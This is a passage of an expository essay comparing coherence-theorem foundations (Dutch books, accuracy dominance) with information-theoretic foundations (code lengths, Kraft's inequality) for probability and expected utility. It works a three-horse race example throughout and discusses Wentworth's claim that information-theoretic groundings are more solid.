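# Information-theoretic and coherence-theorem foundations for probability and agency

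## What are the two foundations, and what are they meant to justify?

Probability theory is a branch of mathematics that also serves as a model of uncertain belief. In this model, a person holds each proposition with some credence, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1, and credences combine by the same rules as the chances of dice and cards. Decision theory adds a model of choice, in which a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Economists, statisticians and philosophers rely on both models, but neither is obviously right. Nothing in the ordinary idea of being fairly confident implies that confidence comes in numbers, or that those numbers follow the rules of probability.

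Two bodies of theory offer reasons why they should. The better known is a set of coherence theorems, which show that anyone whose beliefs or preferences lack a certain consistent structure is open to a dominated outcome. An outcome is dominated if some available alternative is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. The other is information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a mathematics of communication. Its arguments start from codes, compression and summaries of evidence, and for most of the field's history they have had nothing to do with what anyone wants.

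### Beliefs and choices at a horse race

Suppose exactly one of three horses, Archer, Bishop and Comet, will win a race. A spectator has credence 1/2 that Archer will win, 1/4 that Bishop will and 1/4 that Comet will.

The spectator's credences are supposed to obey the probability axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an elementary version: no probability is negative, the full set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. So if her credence is 1/4 for Bishop and 1/4 for Comet, her credence that one of those two wins has to be 1/2. If she puts it at 2/5, she breaks the axioms. According to psychological studies that the entry cites, people often break them, so the claim that needs justifying is a norm,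 which philosophers call probabilism. Probabilism also assumes that every proposition gets a single sharp number, whereas some rival theories use intervals and others use only comparisons. Kolmogorov's stronger axiom for infinitely many events, countable additivity, is still controversial.

Now she learns that Comet did not win, and nothing else. By the rule of conditionalization she should drop the outcome she has ruled out and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes it, share its credence among the remaining outcomes in proportion to what each had before. That leaves Archer at 2/3 and Bishop at 1/3. In symbols, a person who becomes certain of *E* should replace her old credences P₁ with new ones P₂ such that

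P₂(X) = P₁(X | E) = P₁(X and E) / P₁(E), provided P₁(E) is above zero.

The probability axioms do not contain this rule. A second spectator with the same starting credences might move all of his 1/4 credence in Comet to Bishop and end at 1/2 and 1/2. His credences satisfy the axioms both before and after the news, so any fault lies in how he changed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* accordingly separates constraints on a person's current beliefs from principles about how those beliefs should change, and an argument for one kind of principle need not support the other.

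Choices are subject to a further norm, dominance, which can settle some of them without credences. A spectator at the racecourse may take one of two free tickets. The first yields 4 units of utility if Archer wins, and the second yields 4 units if Archer or Bishop wins. The first ticket is dominated because it yields the same as the second if Archer or Comet wins and less if Bishop wins. Almost nobody defends choosing a dominated option when the choice cannot affect the result of the race, so dominance is an attractive premise for proving claims that people do dispute.

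Most choices are harder than this. Let one ticket pay 4 units if Archer wins and the other 10 units if Comet wins. Neither dominates, since each does better in some case. Expected utility settles the matter with a weighted average,

EU(a) = Σ P(x) u(a, x),

where u(a, x) is the utility of taking option *a* when horse *x* wins. Before any news arrives, the Archer ticket scores ½ × 4 = 2 and the Comet ticket ¼ × 10 = 2.5, so an expected utility maximizer takes the ticket that will be worthless three times in four. The utilities themselves express whatever the agent is after. Johanna Thoma, in a chapter on decision theory, describes two ways to understand the norm: as a requirement of instrumental rationality, which concerns fitting means to given ends, or as an account of what it is for ends to be coherent in the first place. On neither reading does it prescribe what the ends should be.

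An agent can meet the requirements on belief without maximizing expected utility, though writers in the coherence tradition often don't separate belief from choice. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* treats expected utility and probability as "a package deal", so that a reason for one is a reason for the other. But a cautious spectator could have the right credences and conditionalize on whatever she learns, yet always pick the option with the best worst case. Offered a choice between a guaranteed 2 units and the Comet ticket, she takes the 2 units. She has violated neither the probability axioms nor conditionalization, so an argument that justifies only probabilities gives her no reason to choose differently.

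### The same race in bits

Information theory treats the race as a problem of communication. A clerk has to telegraph the winner's name to a distant bookmaker in 0s and 1s, race after race, with the same odds each time. He could use two digits for every horse, but he would need fewer on average with 0 for Archer, 10 for Bishop and 11 for Comet, because Archer wins most often and has the shortest code. The bookmaker can still tell where each name ends without gaps between them. For example, 01110 can only mean Archer, Comet, Bishop.

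The code length of an outcome is the number of bits the code uses for it. For an outcome of probability *p*, the ideal length is −log₂ *p*, which gives 1 bit for Archer and 2 bits for each of the others, matching the clerk's code. Ideal lengths are often not whole numbers, but encoding many results together spreads the rounding over the batch, so the extra length per result approaches zero as the batch grows. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, calls the ideal length surprise, since a less probable outcome is more surprising and has a longer ideal description.

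Entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from a distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

It is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the winner by asking "Was it Archer?" and then, half the time, "Was it Bishop?" The standard textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 2006) gives a similar example and shows that the average for the best questioning scheme is always between the entropy and the entropy plus one.

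A code can suit the wrong odds. Suppose that the clerk mistakenly thinks Comet is the favourite, with probabilities Q of 1/4 for Archer, 1/4 for Bishop and 1/2 for Comet, and gives Comet the one-digit codeword. The average length he then pays, with outcomes following P and a code built for Q, is the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits.

The excess over the entropy, here a quarter of a bit per race, is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler):

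D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)] = H(P, Q) − H(P) = 0.25 bits.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It depends on which distribution is the true one, although people speak of it as a distance. A code designed for three equally likely horses wastes 0.085 bits per race when Archer is really the favourite, while the clerk's original code wastes 0.082 bits per race when the horses are equally likely. If Q gives probability zero to a horse that can win, the divergence is infinite, because the ideal code for Q has no finite codeword for that horse.

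Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let *X* be the winner and *Y* the answer to "Did Archer win?" If the answer is yes, no uncertainty about the winner remains; if it is no, Bishop and Comet are equally likely and 1 bit remains. Each answer comes half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty, H(X | Y), is 0.5 bits, and

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

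The calculation uses the same conditional probabilities that conditionalization requires the spectator to adopt, but it gives no reason to adopt them.

Cover and Thomas note that entropy depends only on a variable's probabilities, not on the values it takes. The race still has an entropy of 1.5 bits even if the spectator stakes her house on Comet. This omission doesn't matter to the telegraph clerk, who doesn't need to know whether a message will ruin somebody, but it is a serious gap in a theory of agents. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* reports a psychologist's complaint that the alternatives in information theory are neutral, structureless and interchangeable, unlike the things people choose between.

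### Wentworth's claim

The comparison that frames this subject comes from *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, which John Wentworth posted on the online forum LessWrong on 18 February 2021. Wentworth (2021) showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of the description of the world's state in a suitably chosen code. Near the end, while discussing what the result might be useful for, he wrote that interpretations of probability based on information theory are "much more solid than interpretations grounded in coherence theorems". He conceded that they deal only with probability, not with goals, agents or utility. But he guessed that purely information-theoretic coherence theorems probably exist and that someone could find them. Coherence theorems usually measure losses in money, and he suggested that these might instead use a physical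 quantity such as negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum.

These remarks are not equally well supported. The claim that information theory leaves out goals follows from the definitions, as the spectator's house shows. Wentworth presented the existence of new theorems only as a hope ("I imagine"). But he stated, without hedging or argument, that the information-theoretic interpretation is more solid. In the post, he identifies no defect in the betting arguments and cites no theorem that favors the information-theoretic interpretation. The equivalence he proved does not support the claim either, because it assumes that probability distributions are the right way to represent a world or a belief.

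One commenter, Adele Lopez, questioned roughly this point. She asked what probabilities mean without reference to any agent, and suggested that the answer has to do with the ability to win, in expectation, at the betting games of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. She had in mind something as simple as a bacterium's chemical sensor, whose states would not be about anything if they did not help the bacterium survive. If she is right, the information-theoretic interpretation rests on something close to the betting one and cannot be the more solid of the two. Philosophers have also tried to supply the kind of argument Wentworth left out. *Bayesianism and Information* (Wilde and Williamson 2015) discusses how one might use information theory to justify the norms of objective Bayesianism, which constrains rational credence more than the axioms do.

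There is still a good reason to want a foundation for probability that does not mention goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an idealized Zen monk who forms beliefs about the world but has no preferences. An argument based on bets does not obviously apply to him, since he does not mind losing, yet it seems that his beliefs could be more coherent or less so. The entry also gives the reply that even such a monk would prefer truth to falsehood.

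### Deriving the axioms and interpreting them

How one judges Wentworth's comparison depends on what a foundation is supposed to do. In the encyclopedia's strict sense, interpreting a formal theory means giving its symbols meanings that make its axioms true. This is easy to do. Suppose three horses, Archer, Bishop and Comet, are in a race. If Archer weighs as much as the other two together, and those two weigh the same, then the horses' shares of the total weight are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These shares satisfy all of Kolmogorov's axioms, but they are not the horses' chances of winning. A useful interpretation must also connect the numbers with belief, evidence or decision.

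A derivation starts with something that might have failed to obey the axioms and shows that it must obey them, or that a rational person's version of it must. De Finetti's account of credence contains both an interpretation and a derivation. He interpreted a person's credence in a proposition as the price at which she would willingly buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the proposition is true. This interpretation alone doesn't show that her credences obey the axioms, because she could name any prices she liked. The derivation comes from a further theorem, that prices which break the axioms expose her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

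The coding definitions on the previous pages only provide an interpretation of probability. They give a clear meaning to a probability of 1/4 (the outcome carries 2 bits of information), but every formula requires a distribution P that already sums to 1. An information-theoretic derivation would have to start with code lengths and obtain the probabilities from them.

What each classical result takes as given also matters. De Finetti derived probabilities from utilities and preferences, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 derived utilities from probabilities and preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 derived both from preferences alone, but needed stronger assumptions about those preferences. Levine presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as the classical coherence theorem, but it cannot justify having probabilistic credences, because its options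 are lotteries, which are already probability distributions. It is a representation theorem, showing that preferences that meet four conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility, and its statement doesn't involve any loss. Levine adds the loss afterwards, with an agent who pays to trade around a circle of preferences and ends up poorer. This is partly why people dispute whether the famous coherence theorems deserve the name.

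Wentworth wrote "interpretations" in one sentence and "groundings" in the next, so his claim could be about meaning or justification. If it is about meaning, the claim is that bits make better sense of probability than bets do, which could be true without giving anyone a reason to have probabilistic credences. If it is about justification, it is much stronger, and a good test case is the spectator who has 1/4 for Bishop, 1/4 for Comet and 2/5 for one or the other. A defender of the claim has to explain what is wrong with her numbers without assuming from the outset that they should be probabilities.

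## Why would a sure loss show that beliefs must be probabilities?

A racegoer has credence 0.5 that Archer will win a three-horse race, 0.3 that Bishop will and 0.3 that Comet will. A bookmaker offers him a ticket on each horse that pays £1 if that horse wins. If he treats his credences as prices, he pays £0.50 for the Archer ticket and £0.30 for each of the others, £1.10 in all. Exactly one horse will win, so he gets back £1 and loses £0.10 whichever horse it is. The bookmaker can arrange this without knowing anything about the horses' chances.

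This is a very simple Dutch book. If the racegoer's credences had been too low, at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from him for £0.90 and collected £1. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, covers both cases with one formula. Let a ticket with stake S pay S if its horse wins and cost qS, so that q is the price per unit of stake. When the racegoer takes a ticket with the same stake on every horse, the bookmaker gains

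S(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 1)

whichever horse wins. If the prices sum to more than 1, the bookmaker profits from a positive S. If they sum to less than 1, he profits from a negative S, which means that he is the one buying. Only prices that sum to exactly 1 are safe.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti arrived at this argument independently. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, after his death, and by then de Finetti had published his own version. Ramsey mentions the sure loss only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to prove.

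### The theorem and its converse

A similar trade guarantees a loss for the spectator with credence 1/4 in Bishop, 1/4 in Comet and 2/5 in "Bishop or Comet". The bookmaker sells her a Bishop ticket and a Comet ticket for £0.25 each, and buys a ticket from her for £0.40 that pays £1 if either wins.

| Winner | Bishop ticket (bought) | Comet ticket (bought) | Bishop-or-Comet ticket (sold) | Her net result |
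|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Bishop | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Comet | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

The proof of additivity is the same table with letters in place of numbers. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, and let Q be her prices. If one of them happens, the £1 she collects on a single ticket cancels the £1 she pays out on the joint one. If neither happens, no ticket pays. So in every case her net result is

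Q(A or B) − Q(A) − Q(B).

If this is negative, she is certain to lose money, and if it is positive, the bookmaker reverses every trade and she loses just the same. She avoids a sure loss only when Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B). The arguments for the remaining axioms are simpler. Someone with credence 0.9 in a certainty will accept £0.90 for a ticket on which she is certain to owe £1, and someone with a negative credence will pay another person to take a ticket from her.

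None of this would favour probabilities if people who obeyed the axioms could also face a sure loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman ruled this out in 1955 by separately proving the converse theorem: if prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses whatever happens. For any set of bets on the race, the bettor's net results can be averaged over the three possible winners, with each result weighted by her price for that horse. A ticket with stake S costs qS for certain and pays S with weight q, so it contributes zero to the average. The average for the whole set is therefore zero, which means her results cannot all be negative.

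### A book against changes of mind

David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who break the rule of conditionalization, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Its target can be the spectator who starts with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and plans, if Comet loses, to give all of Comet's share to Bishop, which leaves Archer at 1/2 instead of 2/3. Before the race, the bookmaker sells him three tickets at prices that are fair by his credences:

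- for £12, a ticket that pays £24 if Archer wins;
- for £4, a ticket that pays £16 if Comet wins;
- for £3, a ticket that pays £4 if Comet loses.

He has spent £19. If Comet wins, he collects £16 and is £3 down. If Comet loses, he collects £4, and the bookmaker offers to buy back the Archer ticket. With a credence of 1/2 in Archer, he accepts £12 for it, which again leaves him £3 down.

The Archer and Comet tickets together amount to a conditional bet. He pays £16 for a ticket that pays £24 if Archer wins, and he gets his money back if Comet wins. The price is 2/3 of the payout, which matches his old credence in Archer given that Comet loses. He sells the bet for 1/2 of the payout, or £12, so he loses £4 on it whenever Comet loses. The £3 ticket moves part of this loss to the case where Comet wins.

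The bookmaker needs to know in advance how the spectator will change their credences in response to the news. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit against a person who has no fixed plan and ends up with credences that differ from the conditional ones. Lewis's Dutch book therefore counts, at most, against planning to depart from conditionalization.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further limit, found by J. Dmitri Gallow, which is that the propositions a person might learn must not overlap. Suppose a friend will tell the spectator either "Comet lost" or "Bishop lost". If Archer wins, both are true. Conditionalizing on either one raises her credence in Archer from 1/2 to 2/3, so a bookmaker can buy an Archer ticket from her for £0.50 now and sell it back for £0.67 later, and she loses money even though she followed the rule. She can avoid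 this by conditionalizing on the fact that her friend chose to name that horse, since the friend's possible announcements exclude each other. But philosophers usually state the rule without requiring that the propositions not overlap.

### What the bets take for granted

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, divides the argument into three premises. The first is that a person's credences fix the prices she should pay for bets. The second is the Dutch book theorem, by which prices that break the probability axioms lead to a sure loss. The third is that credences are irrational if they require a person to choose a dominated series of options. Since the second premise is a mathematical theorem, a critic has to reject the first or the third.

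**One price for buying and selling.** In Gillies's version of the betting set-up, a psychologist chooses the stake only after the subject has named a price, and may choose a negative stake, which makes the subject the seller. A subject who knew he would be buying would name a low price, and one who knew he would be selling would name a high one. Not knowing which, he has to name the price he believes in. This assumes that he has such a price. Gillies observes that stock market dealers quote two prices, and a cautious spectator might do the same. Suppose she will buy tickets for up to 0.40 on Archer and 0.20 on each of the others, and will sell them for no less than 0.60 and 0.35. Neither list sums to 1, yet nobody can make a Dutch book against her. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 lie between her buying and selling prices, so by those probabilities no trade she accepts has a negative expected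 value. A set of trades that lost in every case would have a negative expected value, so she will never accept such a set. She is safe as long as some probability distribution fits between her prices. Theories of imprecise probability build on this by representing belief as a range or a set of distributions. Without the assumption of a single price, then, the argument gives no reason to have sharp credences.

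Brian Hedden objects to the link between credence and price even for people with sharp credences. The racegoer's Bishop ticket gains him £0.70 if Bishop wins and otherwise loses him £0.30. Weighted by his credences in the three horses, these outcomes sum to 0.3 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.30 = −0.03. If he maximized expected utility, he would refuse the ticket and avoid the sure loss. Price and expected utility agree only if a person's credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

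Pettigrew replies that expected utility is not a reliable guide for incoherent people either. Suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it won't rain, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will and Esther has 0.99. The expected utility formula tells both to pay anything up to the full prize for a bet on rain, although Dima could surely refuse reasonably. Pettigrew suggests that a person may act on either rule, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a dominated series of choices. This restores the argument, but it needs a stronger premise about what makes credences irrational.

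Reading credences off betting prices assumes that the value of money is linear. Suppose a woman has £100, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and her credence that it will rain is 1/2. She will pay at most £43.75 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and will sell one for no less than £56.25. Her prices don't reveal her credence, though there is nothing wrong with it. De Finetti at first proposed keeping the stakes small compared with the bettor's wealth. Ramsey worried that people would not bother with trifles, and measured stakes in utility instead. Gillies prefers money, because he doubts that anyone can compare the value of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. Using utility also makes the foundation of probability depend on a theory of preference. De Finetti himself later moved towards utility, and in one of his last papers he gave up the betting approach in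 favour of scoring forecasts.

The Dutch book works only if the racegoer's willingness to buy each of his three tickets separately carries over to buying all three together. Offered the set for £1.10, he could see that it returns only £1 and refuse. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus could also reasonably accept either of two $2 wagers but not both. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz adds that buying a bet can change the chance of winning it. A woman who is nearly sure that she will buy no bets today would be foolish to pay much for a bet on that, because buying it would make her lose.

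The Dutch book argument for additivity assumes that every bet is eventually settled. Suppose the racecourse loses the photo-finish film. The stewards know that Archer lost, but they will never find out which of Bishop and Comet won, so the joint ticket pays and the single tickets never do. The spectator who values the joint ticket at 2/5 and the single tickets at 1/4 each is now even worse off, because she pays £1 on the joint ticket and collects nothing. But a bettor who values the joint ticket at 3/5, which is too high by the axioms, no longer faces a sure loss. The bookmaker would sell him the joint ticket for £0.60 and buy the two single tickets for £0.50. If the film is lost, he collects £1, owes nothing and ends up £0.90 ahead. The argument therefore supports only half of additivity: his credence in "A or B" must be at least the sum of his credences in A and in B, but it may be greater.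 Bets on open mathematical conjectures may also never be settled, since mathematicians may never prove or refute the conjectures. Brian Weatherson has given a Dutch book argument for a modified set of probability axioms based on intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not automatically true.

### A symptom rather than a threat

Even if all these assumptions hold, the racegoer can avoid losing money by staying at home. He might even profit from his credences, because he is as ready to sell the three tickets for £1.10 as to buy them, and a careless bookmaker who bought them would give him a sure gain of ten pence. Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book and notes that it seems to support incoherence exactly as well as the Dutch book supports coherence. His solution is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people will then also take a sure gain if offered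 one, while only incoherent people will take a sure loss. This removes the symmetry between the two arguments, but it does not explain why a loss that nobody is likely to inflict should matter to the racegoer.

Many defenders of the argument reply that the fault lies in the inconsistency behind the loss, not in the loss itself. Ramsey objected that if a person broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on how somebody described the options to him. Brian Skyrms made this the core of the argument, and Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". For example, the spectator with credence 2/5 in "Bishop or Comet" values a Bishop ticket and a Comet ticket at £0.50 together, but values a Bishop-or-Comet ticket, which pays exactly the same, at £0.40. The bookmaker merely makes this inconsistency visible by selling her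 the pair at the higher price and buying the equivalent single ticket from her at the lower one. She has two values for the same thing even if no such bookmaker exists. Armendt allows that the fault may be minor, and that a big enough reward could make it worth having.

This argument is better but narrower. It assumes that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values, since otherwise she could prefer the single ticket without inconsistency. It also doesn't obviously apply to every axiom. Suppose a woman hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and her credence in it is 0.9. The version of the axioms that covers all necessary truths requires a credence of 1, and a bookmaker can exploit her. But she hasn't given the same thing two different values, and 0.9 may be a sensible response to her evidence. One could insist that a ticket on a necessary truth is the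 same thing as a sure pound, but then her mistake is ignorance of mathematics rather than a divided mind.

A sure loss over time does not always show that someone is irrational. In William Talbott's example, a woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, and she knows that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and her credence will be 0.1. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket now for £0.99 that pays £1 if she ate spaghetti last night, then buy it back in a year for £0.10. She would lose £0.89 only because she has an ordinary memory, and lowering her credence to 0.1 today would make her less rational.

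David Christensen tried to remove the argument's dependence on preferences. He considers "simple agents" who value only money, and value it linearly. If such an agent has incoherent credences, they justify bets that are certain to lose, so he argues that the credences must be defective, and that they would be defective in anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this last step fails because the argument has found a defect only in the combination of her credences with her preferences. Schwarz tries a more careful version. For any incoherent person, he imagines a counterpart with the same credences who maximizes expected utility and cares only about the money from whichever bet he is offered. The counterpart ends up with a sure loss, and since nothing is wrong with his desires or his decision rule, something must be wrong with his beliefs. Schwarz admits that, because the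 counterpart doesn't care about his total winnings, it isn't clear why losing overall is irrational for him. If he did care about the total, he could turn down the bets as a package.

The inconsistency reading therefore applies to people who value bets by their credences, in a currency where a set of bets is worth the sum of what each is worth. If their credences aren't additive, their valuations contradict each other. The reading doesn't apply to someone who has beliefs but no preferences, because that person wouldn't value bets at all.

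### Accuracy without bets

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, evaluates credences by how close they are to the truth rather than by the bets they lead to. He gives a true proposition the value 1 and a false one the value 0, so a credence of 0.9 in a true proposition is more accurate than one of 0.6. Joyce holds that a rational person should aim for this graded accuracy, much as a person with yes-or-no beliefs should aim to believe what is true.

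His example is a person with credence 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X. One can measure her error by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth and taking the average, which meteorologists call the Brier score. If X is true, her error is (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10. If X is false, it is (0.6² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.50. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 do better either way:

| | Error if X is true | Error if X is false |
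|---|---|---|
| Credences 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Credences 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The reason is geometrical. Each pair of credences is a point on a plane. The two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. From (0.6, 0.2), the nearest point on this line is (0.7, 0.3). The step to that point is at a right angle to the line, so by Pythagoras's theorem it reduces the squared distance to both corners by the same amount. Similarly, the spectator with credences of 1/4, 1/4 and 2/5 would be closer to the truth with about 0.217, 0.217 and 0.433, whichever horse wins.

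In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Joel Predd and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a large family of error measures. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower error in every possible case. For a coherent set, no other set has an error that is never higher and sometimes lower. The theorem therefore plays the role of both the Dutch book theorem and its converse. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) identifies the coherent set with lower error as the one nearest the incoherent set, under a notion of distance that matches the error measure, so the choice of measure affects which set this is. The 2007 proof assumes that a person's total error is the sum of her errors on separate propositions, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches a similar result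 under much weaker conditions.

Judging credences by their error avoids several objections to the betting argument. Nobody has to buy or sell anything, so it doesn't matter whether money has linear value or whether bets that are fair separately are also fair together. Unproved conjectures are also less of a problem, because as long as a conjecture is either true or false, a credence in it has some error, even if nobody ever finds out how much. But the argument still assumes sharp credences, and its error measure needs a defence.

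A different measure can reverse the result. Suppose error is the absolute difference between credence and truth, added up over the three horses. Credences of 1/3 in each horse then have an error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever horse wins, while credences of 0 in all three have an error of 1. So by this measure, someone who is certain that no horse will win is always more accurate than someone who spreads her credence evenly, even though one of the horses must win.

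The usual objection to the plain gap is that it rewards exaggeration. Someone with credence 0.7 in X minimizes her expected error by reporting 1 under this measure, but by reporting 0.7 under squared error. Statisticians call a measure proper if reporting one's actual credence always minimizes expected error, and Predd and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous proper measures. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score, which is the ideal code length for what happened, given the forecast.

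A sceptic can question whether this is neutral. The test for propriety calculates expected error by weighting X by 0.7 and not-X by 0.3, so it assumes credences that already sum to 1. Hedden made the same complaint about the betting prices. A defender can reply that the test assumes only that probabilistic credences are sometimes acceptable, not that they are the only acceptable ones. That assumption is weaker than probabilism, but it is still specifically about probabilities. Joyce criticizes Roger Rosenkrantz's earlier argument, which used the Brier score, for begging the question, and tries to derive the theorem from general constraints on any reasonable measure of accuracy. The strength of the accuracy argument depends largely on whether someone who doubts probabilism should accept such constraints.

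Accuracy can also conflict with evidence. Suppose the person with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X has excellent evidence that the chance of X is 0.6. She should keep her credence in X and raise her credence in not-X to 0.4. But if X is true, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have an error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for her original credences. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are more accurate than her original ones whether or not X is true, but they don't fit her evidence. Dominance shows that her credences have a fault, but not how to repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* tentatively answers people who put evidence first by noting that philosophers have also built accuracy arguments for other principles about evidence, including conditionalization and the principle that credences should match known chances.

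## How does information theory arrive at probabilities?

The logarithmic score turns a forecast into a code length. We can also go from code lengths to probabilities. Suppose the telegraph clerk has no opinion about the horses' chances and decides only how many digits to use for each name.

### Which code lengths are possible

The clerk would like every codeword to be short, but each short codeword limits the choices for the others. If Archer and Bishop get one binary digit each, their codewords have to be 0 and 1, and Comet's codeword must begin with one of these. If Archer's is 0 and Comet's is 00, the bookmaker cannot tell a win for Comet from two wins in a row for Archer. An unambiguous code with a given set of codeword lengths exists exactly when the Kraft sum, which adds up 2 to the power of minus the codeword length over all the messages, is at most 1.

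| Lengths for Archer, Bishop, Comet | Kraft sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 | Decodable, for example with 0, 10, 11 |
| 1, 1, 2 | ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25 | No decodable code exists |
| 2, 2, 2 | ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 0.75 | Decodable, but dominated by 1, 2, 2 |

In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the bookmaker always knows where a name ends. By Kraft's inequality, a prefix code with a given list of codeword lengths exists if and only if the Kraft sum of those lengths is at most 1 (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008, *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*).

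One can prove this by writing the numbers between 0 and 1 in binary. The codeword 10 corresponds to the numbers that begin 0.10, which form the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. A codeword of length ℓ corresponds to an interval of length 2^−ℓ. In a prefix code no two intervals overlap, because a number in both would begin with both codewords, and the shorter codeword would then be the beginning of the longer. The intervals all lie between 0 and 1, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any list of codeword lengths whose Kraft sum is at most 1, one can lay the corresponding intervals end to end from 0, longest first. Each interval then starts at a whole multiple of its own length, so it contains exactly the numbers that begin with one particular codeword, and these codewords form a prefix code.

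Some decodable codes are not prefix codes. With 0 for Archer, 01 for Bishop and 11 for Comet, Archer's codeword is the start of Bishop's, but the bookmaker can decode any complete message by reading it backwards. Brockway McMillan proved in 1956 that every uniquely decodable code has a Kraft sum of at most 1, so these codes allow no set of lengths that a prefix code doesn't. Applied to the lengths 1, 1 and 2, his argument starts with *n* races in a row. Multiplying out (½ + ½ + ¼)ⁿ gives one term, 2^−L, for each sequence of winners, where L is the total length of its message. There are only 2^L strings of length L, so if no two sequences share a message, the terms for that length add up to at most 1. The total length lies between *n* and 2*n*, which allows *n* + 1 different values, so the whole sum is at most *n* + 1. But 1.25¹² is about 14.6, which is more than 13, so over twelve races at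 least two sequences of winners must share a message. The same argument rules out any Kraft sum above 1, because its *n*th power grows exponentially while the bound grows only linearly.

Now give each horse the number q = 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its code length. These numbers are positive and add up to at most 1. A dominance argument shows that they should add up to exactly 1. Suppose the clerk uses 10 for Archer, 00 for Bishop and 01 for Comet. No codeword begins with 11, so the second digit of Archer's codeword is unnecessary, and dropping it shortens the message when Archer wins and changes nothing otherwise. The clerk can make the same kind of improvement whenever the Kraft sum is below 1. If the longest codeword has *m* digits, the sum falls short of 1 by at least 2^−m, and shortening a longest codeword by one digit adds exactly 2^−m to the sum. When the sum is 1, the clerk cannot shorten one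 codeword without lengthening another.

So a list of lengths is undominated exactly when its numbers q sum to 1, much as a set of betting prices is safe exactly when it sums to 1. The clerk only has to prefer shorter messages for this to hold, and he doesn't need any credences.

Whole-number lengths allow only the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but encoding races in batches again allows values in between. Five races have 243 possible results, and there are 256 strings of eight binary digits, so he can use 1.6 digits per race, close to the 1.585 that corresponds to a probability of 1/3. Fractional lengths below are averages of this kind.

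The clerk can't use dominance to choose between undominated codes, since codeword lengths 2, 2, 1 have the same Kraft sum as 1, 2, 2. If the record is finished, he can choose by counting how often each winner appears. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove Shannon's coding theorem for the letters of a single text, using each letter's frequency in place of its probability. If Archer won four of the last eight races and the others won two each, every prefix code that gives each winner a codeword needs at least 8 × 1.5 = 12 digits for the record. The lengths 1, 2, 2 need exactly 12, and 2, 2, 1 need 14. This calculation uses only the counts, with nothing random or uncertain, but a clerk who has to choose a code before the races doesn't have them.

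### Events and successive messages

The Kraft inequality gives a number to each horse but none to "Bishop or Comet", because the clerk never sends that message. If we define the event's number as the sum 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the probability axioms hold. But this makes additivity true by definition, and additivity is the axiom that the spectator with credences of 1/4, 1/4 and 2/5 violates.

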